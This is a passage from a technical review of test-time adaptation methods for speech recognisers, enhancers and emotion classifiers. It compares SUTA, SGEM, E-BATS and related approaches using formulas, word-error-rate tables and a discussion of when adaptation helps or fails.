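Huang and colleagues' Hakka corpus would allow a much cleaner test for microphones, because eight devices recorded every sentence at once. One model could train on 183 hours from a single microphone, and another on the same sentences, each taken at random from one of seven microphones. Speakers, words, hours and training steps would be equal, so any difference on the eighth microphone would come from the variety of devices. Repeating both runs with half the sentences would measure the effect of the amount of data. The single-microphone run would have to be repeated with each of the seven devices and the results averaged, because the choice of microphone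 alone changed the error rate considerably in the original study.

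## Adapting the model to each recording

Augmentation prepares a recogniser for changes its developers could foresee. A recording with an unforeseen change still contains evidence of how the sound was altered. Test-time adaptation (TTA) uses that recording, without a transcript, to adjust the recogniser before it outputs the final text.

Like adaptation, fine-tuning changes the model, but developers do it in advance, usually with transcripts, and then use the same model for every recording. Input correction works on each recording separately, but it changes the sound or its features and leaves the recogniser unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes adaptation from spending more computation on an unchanged model, for instance by generating several transcripts and picking one. In the survey's terms, adaptation changes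 the model's state, which includes its weights and any small learned vector that developers add to its inputs.

### SUTA and the entropy loss

*Listen, Adapt, Better WER* introduced SUTA (single-utterance test-time adaptation), the first such method for speech recognition. It starts from a wav2vec 2.0 model with a CTC output layer, trained on LibriSpeech, and treats each recording as follows:

1. The recogniser processes the recording and gives a probability for every letter, and for the blank, at each time step.
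2. Software computes a loss from these probabilities alone, skipping the steps where the blank is most probable.
3. Gradient descent slightly changes the early convolutional layers and the normalisation layers to lower the loss.
4. After ten rounds of this, the adapted model transcribes the recording.
5. Software restores the original weights before the next recording.

One part of the loss is the average entropy over the $L$ time steps, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of symbol $j$ at step $i$:

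$$\mathcal L_{\text{ent}}=-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_j p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

The central weakness of entropy minimisation is that its loss does not depend on what the speaker said. Suppose that at one step the recogniser gives "k" a probability of 0.5, "c" 0.3 and "t" 0.2, and an update changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.61 nats whether the speaker said "kitchen" or "chicken". The update is an improvement if the word was "kitchen", but if it was "chicken", the update has halved the probability of the correct letter.

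Such a loss can correct errors because all time steps share the same weights. At a single step, it can only reinforce the letter that is already most probable, so corrections have to come from the other steps. If noise has shifted the features in much the same way throughout the recording, a weight change that sharpens the predictions for clear sounds may also undo part of the shift at a doubtful one, and "c" may become more probable than "k".

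For this to work, the clear sounds must have a strong influence on the update. With plain entropy they don't, because their entropy is already close to zero. SUTA therefore divides the network's scores $o_{ij}$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(o_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(o_{ij'}/T)}$$

A confident step might put 99% on one letter and 1% on another. At $T=1$, the doubtful step in the example pushes up the score of its most likely letter 3.7 times as strongly as this confident step does. At $T=2.5$, which SUTA uses, the confident step pushes 3.3 times as strongly as the doubtful one. On CHiME-3, a set of newspaper sentences with background noise, adaptation reduced the WER from 31.2% to 29.9% with $T=1$ and to 25.0% with $T=2.5$.

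The other part of SUTA's loss, minimum class confusion, has 70% of the weight and penalises giving probability to two different letters at once. As printed in the paper, it equals $1-\sum_j p_{ij}^2$ at each step, so in the example it falls from 0.62 to 0.34, again whichever letter is right. Either loss alone worked nearly as well as the two together, with WERs of 25.5% and 25.4% on CHiME-3.

The choice of which weights to change mattered more. Changing only the convolutional layers, which process the waveform first, gave 25.1%, compared with 26.7% for the whole network and 28.8% for only the normalisation layers. This fits the idea that a shift in the sound is best corrected near the input, but changing the whole network may also have done worse because a single recording provides very little data for adjusting it.

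On LibriSpeech's "other" part with added Gaussian noise, SUTA reduced the WER from 24.4% to 16.7%. Some of this improvement was unrelated to the noise, because SUTA also reduced the WER on the original recordings, from 8.6% to 7.3%. The noise added 15.8 points before adaptation and 9.4 points after it, so SUTA removed about 40% of the noise's effect. The researchers chose their settings on this noisy set, so that figure is probably a little too high. With the same settings, the WER fell from 36.8% to 31.2% on Common Voice and from 13.2% to 11.9% on TED talks.

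A simpler method, which trains the model on its own best transcript as a pseudo-label, reduced the WER on the noisy set only to 23.1%. It gives a letter with a probability of 0.5 the same weight as one with a probability of 0.99.

### From time steps to sentences

SUTA judges each time step separately, but transducers and encoder-decoder models choose each token partly from the text so far. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SGEM*, therefore used beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts and extends the most probable ones, to find a good complete transcript first. They then ran the model again with that transcript as the preceding text and adapted it using the resulting probabilities. They replaced ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy:

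$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary entropy. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes $-\ln\max_j p_j$, the loss for a pseudo-label. Kim and colleagues used values of 1.25 and 1.5, so their loss lies between the entropy and the pseudo-label loss. A further term lowers the probabilities of tokens that are already very unlikely.

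The table gives the average WER over 12 test sets, most of them with added noise.

| Recogniser | No adaptation (%) | SUTA (%) | SGEM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC | 41.4 | 34.1 | 33.4 |
| Conformer with CTC | 43.1 | 39.3 | 38.4 |
| Conformer transducer | 22.4 | 20.8 | 20.6 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the basic idea. Sentence-level scoring adds less than a point and is slow. Kim and colleagues report 0.77 seconds of adaptation per second of speech, compared with 0.115 for SUTA in its own paper, though on partly different hardware and models. Weighting time steps differently doesn't seem to help much either. *Advancing Test-Time Adaptation in Wild Acoustic Test Settings* weights non-silent steps by confidence and encourages neighbouring steps to agree, since a speech sound usually lasts several steps. In the later comparison in *E-BATS*, this method and SUTA had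 the same WER on CHiME-3 (26.8%) and Common Voice (31.5%).

SGEM has the same central weakness. In noise from neighbours, wav2vec 2.0 with an external language model had a WER of 91.6%. SUTA raised it to 107.9% and SGEM to 106.7%. If the noise contained the neighbours' speech, as its name suggests, the recogniser may have been transcribing them instead of the intended speaker, and adaptation would have made it more confident in their words.

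#### Adaptation against a language model

An external language model can also settle doubtful letters. *SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) compared this approach with SUTA on 18 test sets. SUTA was better on nine of ten kinds of noise, while the language model was better on the TED talks and all six foreign accents. On the accents, the language model's average WER was 17.2%, compared with 19.1% for SUTA.

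Applying SUTA before the language model often gave worse results than using the language model alone. On Spanish-accented English, the WER was 15.4% with only the language model and 16.5% with both. This is probably because adaptation makes the recogniser overconfident. If the recogniser gives "k" a probability of 0.5 and "c" 0.3, a language model with equal weight can reverse the choice if it assigns "c" 1.7 times the probability of "k". If adaptation changes the recogniser's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.15, the language model would have to assign "c" 5.3 times the probability of "k".

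The best number of adaptation steps before using the language model was eight for Gaussian noise, two for the TED talks and one for the Spanish accent. Huang, Lin and Lee therefore choose the number separately for each recording. They keep the steps at which the recogniser's confidence is high enough, then pick the one whose transcript the language model assigns the highest probability. This lowered the average WER to 19.9%, compared with 21.3% for SUTA alone and 22.4% for the language model alone.

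### Keeping the changes from one recording to the next

Resetting the weights after each recording discards what the model has learned about a microphone or a room. Keeping them preserves this knowledge but also lets mistakes accumulate. The model becomes more confident in a wrong letter, outputs it more often, and then learns from those outputs. In the extreme case, it outputs the same letter or the blank at every step. This output has zero entropy, so it minimizes the loss even though the transcript is useless.

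AWMC, a method that Lee, Kim and Chang published in 2023, tries to prevent this with three linked copies of the model, called the anchor, the leader and the chaser. Methods of this family train one copy on pseudo-labels from a steadier one. In the usual form, the steadier copy's weights $\theta_a$ follow those of the main copy, $\theta_m$, slowly:

$$\theta_a\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_a+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_m$$

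If $\gamma$ is 0.99, one bad recording moves the steadier copy only 1% of the way towards the damaged copy. DSUTA, a variant of SUTA, also combines fast and slow updates, and resets the model when it detects that the kind of sound has changed.

*E-BATS* compares these methods on the same wav2vec 2.0 model, using CHiME-3 recordings from a bus, a café, a street and a pedestrian area, one after another.

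| Method | LibriSpeech "other" (%) | With strong Gaussian noise (%) | CHiME-3, mixed places (%) | Common Voice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 8.6 | 54.5 | 34.2 | 36.8 |
| SUTA, reset each time | 7.3 | 34.1 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| SUTA, never reset | 13.1 | 37.0 | 32.6 | 135.0 |
| AWMC | 9.5 | 31.8 | 33.9 | 37.9 |
| DSUTA | 9.0 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 36.1 |

Without resets, SUTA collapses on Common Voice, where the speaker and device keep changing. AWMC avoids the collapse but hardly improves on the original model outside Gaussian noise. The comparison may understate AWMC's performance, because its code hadn't been released and the test relied on the published settings and another team's implementation. Keeping the changes helps when the noise stays the same, as it did for DSUTA under Gaussian noise. On clean or varied speech, plain SUTA with resets is the better choice.

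### Adaptation without gradients

Gradient descent needs a lot of memory, because the software has to store the output of every layer until it has computed the updates. E-BATS avoids this by leaving all the weights fixed. It adds one vector $s$ of 512 numbers to the features $z_i$ that the convolutional layers produce at every time step:

$$\hat z_i=z_i+s$$

This resembles subtracting the average from a log-mel spectrogram, which also shifts every frame by the same amount. It is justified by the earlier finding that noise mostly moves the mean of these vectors and hardly changes their spread. Subtracting the recording's own mean would also remove information about the words, so E-BATS searches for a suitable vector instead. It draws 50 candidates at random, runs the network with each, and then draws new candidates near the ones with the lowest loss. E-BATS carries part of the search's state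 over to the next recording, using a moving average like the one above.

The loss includes entropy and two measures of how far the network's internal vectors are from stored averages for clean LibriSpeech recordings. One measure compares averages over the whole recording, and the other compares averages for each letter the model predicts.

The stored averages prevent collapse. When the search minimised only entropy and carried over its state without smoothing, 37.5% of the transcripts for the mixed CHiME-3 recordings were blank or a single repeated character, and the WER was 49.6%. Adding the whole-recording comparison cut the share of such transcripts to 0.6% and the WER to 25.5%. The letter-by-letter comparison lowered the WER by only another 0.1 points. A developer therefore needs some statistics from the original training domain, but not the recordings themselves.

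*E-BATS* reports results for two base models, both fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. The table gives WER in percent.

| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 base, unadapted | With SUTA | With E-BATS | HuBERT large, unadapted | With SUTA | With E-BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech "other" | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 13.9 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 54.5 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
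| CHiME-3 | 34.2 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 14.2 | 14.0 |
| TED talks | 13.2 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Common Voice | 36.8 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 21.4 | 18.4 | 20.1 |

On the weaker model, E-BATS beats SUTA wherever the shift is large. The gain on CHiME-3 is greater for real noisy recordings, where the WER falls from 50.7% to 33.1%, than for simulated ones, where it falls from 17.8% to 14.9%. On HuBERT large, however, SUTA is better in five of the six rows, and E-BATS slightly worsens the results for undisturbed speech and TED talks.

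In every row, the larger model without adaptation also does better than the smaller model with the best adaptation. A team that can use a better recogniser should probably do that before trying adaptation.

E-BATS saves memory. With HuBERT large, it used about 1.1 gigabytes for a one-second recording and 1.9 for a 35-second one, while the leading gradient methods used 6 to 12 gigabytes for 30 seconds. Its speed is much less certain because the paper gives no timings. The paper uses operation counts to argue that E-BATS should be faster than DSUTA, but gives little weight to the 50 network runs in each round. Over 25 rounds, that is 1,250 runs for one recording, compared with ten updates for SUTA. The search can stop early, but the paper acknowledges that the delay could be a problem where a quick answer matters.

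### Speech-input language models

A speech-input language model has billions of weights, so changing all of them for one recording is impractical. In *SLM-TTA*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted Phi-4-Multimodal by changing only its normalisation layers and the first convolutional layers of its audio encoder, which hold 2.6 million of its 5.6 billion weights, or about 0.05%. The model first generated its full output for a batch of five recordings. They then adjusted the selected weights in up to five steps to lower the entropy of the generated tokens, ran the model again to produce new output, and reset the weights.

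With noise between 5 decibels weaker and 5 decibels stronger than the speech, the WER on LibriSpeech's "clean" part fell from 5.83% to 4.99%. With milder noise and room echoes, it fell from 32.7% to 26.3%. Pseudo-labels reduced WER less in both cases. The method also improved speech translation by about two points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, but accuracy on questions about audio rose only from 36.1% to 36.8%. Placing a denoiser in front of the model consistently worsened results, so Wu and colleagues dropped it.

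These are the best results from a range of settings, and the best setting varied. In noise, it helped to ignore tokens with a probability below 0.8. Without this filter, the WER fell to 5.23% after three steps but rose to 5.49% after five. In echoing rooms, results were better without the filter, perhaps because too few tokens passed it. The gain may be smaller in practice, because someone who doesn't know in advance what is wrong with the sound can't choose between the two settings.

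Wu and colleagues don't report hallucinations separately. This omission matters for this kind of model because a decoder can assign very high probability to the "you" in an invented "thank you". Lowering the entropy would make such a phrase even more probable, and a confidence filter would not remove it.

### Emotion recognition

Entropy minimisation mostly fails for speech emotion recognition. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) tested 11 methods on three shifts: new speakers, a change from scripted to improvised dialogue, and a change to another corpus. The table shows accuracy. IEMOCAP contains conversations between actors, and RAVDESS contains recordings of actors speaking two fixed sentences with different emotions.

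| Shift | No adaptation (%) | SUTA (%) | DSUTA (%) | Best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New speakers, IEMOCAP | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 67.6 |
| New speakers, RAVDESS | 72.5 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 73.8 |
| Scripted to improvised | 51.3 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| New corpus, tested on RAVDESS | 37.8 | 31.1 | 30.5 | 43.8 |
| New corpus, tested on IEMOCAP | 50.0 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

Dong and colleagues blame the assumption that each recording has one right label. A voice can sound both sad and angry, so a model that divides its probability between the two may be correct. The number of outputs probably matters too. A transcript has many letters, so the model can use the clear ones to help resolve the doubtful ones, but an emotion recogniser gives only one label per clip. With nothing else in the recording to learn from, lowering the entropy mainly reinforces the first guess.

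The largest gain, on RAVDESS, came from T3A, which doesn't use gradients. It takes the recordings that the model classifies most confidently, averages their vectors for each emotion, and assigns every recording to the emotion whose average fits best. But avoiding gradients doesn't always improve accuracy. LAME, which also doesn't use them, reduced accuracy on the same test to 28.7%.

How well adaptation works also depends on the kind of shift. In *E-BATS*, adaptation raised an emotion recogniser's accuracy under strong Gaussian noise from 38.8% to 43.4%. Noise changes how a voice sounds but not the emotion it expresses. Moving from scripted to improvised speech changes how people express anger or sadness, so the same sound may need a different label. This is a conditional shift, and unlabelled recordings can't show what the new labels should be.

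### Adapting a speech enhancer

An enhancer outputs sound, not a choice among labels, so it has no comparable label entropy to lower. Kammoun, Leglaive and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Enhancement with an Autoregressive Speech Prior*, used a second network instead. They trained this network, the prior, on clean speech to predict each frame from the frames before it, so it can calculate how probable a stretch of sound would be as clean speech. The enhancer has a distribution $q_\phi(x\mid y)$ over clean speech $x$ given the noisy recording $y$, and adaptation moves this towards the prior $p_\theta(x)$:

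$$\min_\phi\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\phi(x\mid y)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

The enhancer adapts to each recording through up to 20 small updates, using only one second of its audio. It then processes the whole recording, and its weights are reset to their original values before the next recording.

The prior measures only whether the output sounds like clean speech, so output can score well without containing the speaker's words. If adaptation runs too long, the output fits the prior but no longer matches the recording, much as entropy minimisation can end in one repeated letter. Quality improved over the first few steps and then declined.

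Kammoun and colleagues scored quality with DNSMOS, on a scale from 1 to 5. On real noisy recordings, stopping each adaptation at its best step raised the overall score from 3.09 to 3.27. But they chose that step using DNSMOS, so the result is circular. When a simple model predicted the stopping point beforehand, the gain was only 0.05, and it was zero on EARS-WHAM, whose noise resembled the enhancer's training noise.

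Adaptation helped most when the enhancer had left a lot of noise, and it could make an already clean output worse. Kammoun and colleagues can estimate how much it will help from the prior's score for the unadapted output. A practical system could use the same score to decide when to skip adaptation. The benefit for speech recognition remains doubtful, because audio with a better quality score can still produce more transcription errors.

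### When adaptation is likely to help

Adaptation learns from the model's first output, so most of that output should be right. A high word error rate (WER) can be misleading here, because a CTC model learns from letters, and most letters can be right even when most words are wrong. If a recogniser gets 88% of letters right, and errors are independent, it spells only 46% of six-letter words correctly, a WER of 54% on those words. SUTA and E-BATS greatly reduced errors under strong Gaussian noise, even though more than half the words were wrong at first.

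The results for neighbour noise don't show a clear threshold either. In Huang, Lin and Lee's tests, SUTA reduced the WER from 81.7% to 64.6%, while in Kim and colleagues' tests with a language model, it made a WER of 91.6% worse. The content of the errors probably matters as well as their number, because scattered errors may cancel out across a recording, while errors from consistently transcribing the wrong speaker won't.

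For adaptation to help, the errors should also come from mismatch, because adaptation can't restore lost information. In the earlier "seat" and "feet" example, a well-trained recogniser correctly gives the two words probabilities of 60% and 40% after filtering. Adaptation could change these to 99% and 1%. The entropy would fall from 0.67 to 0.06, but the recogniser would still be wrong in 40% of cases. A monitor that checks for low confidence would also no longer flag these words.

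Most of the evidence concerns noise and accents, and results for pitch are rare. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) includes a test on single spoken commands, which are a hard case because they are so short. Recomputing the network's normalisation statistics from the altered recordings lowered the error rate from 26.7% to 26.1% after pitch changes and from 25.8% to 22.5% after time stretching. The error rate rose from 36.5% to 36.8% after amplitude changes. The paper's more elaborate method did better than the other methods tested on everything except time stretching.

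Short recordings provide little data for adaptation. On CHiME-3, SUTA reduced WER by about 12% relative for utterances under two seconds and about 17.5% for longer ones. An utterance of one or two words contains few different letters, so the model can more easily collapse into predicting only one of them. Carrying over changes from earlier recordings helps if the same person is still speaking into the same microphone, but it can increase errors if the speaker has changed.

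SUTA also needs the whole utterance before it can begin, so in this form it doesn't suit live captions. If a call centre knows that all its calls now go through a particular codec, training the model once on speech that has passed through that codec is better, because it uses correct transcripts and adds no delay to the calls.
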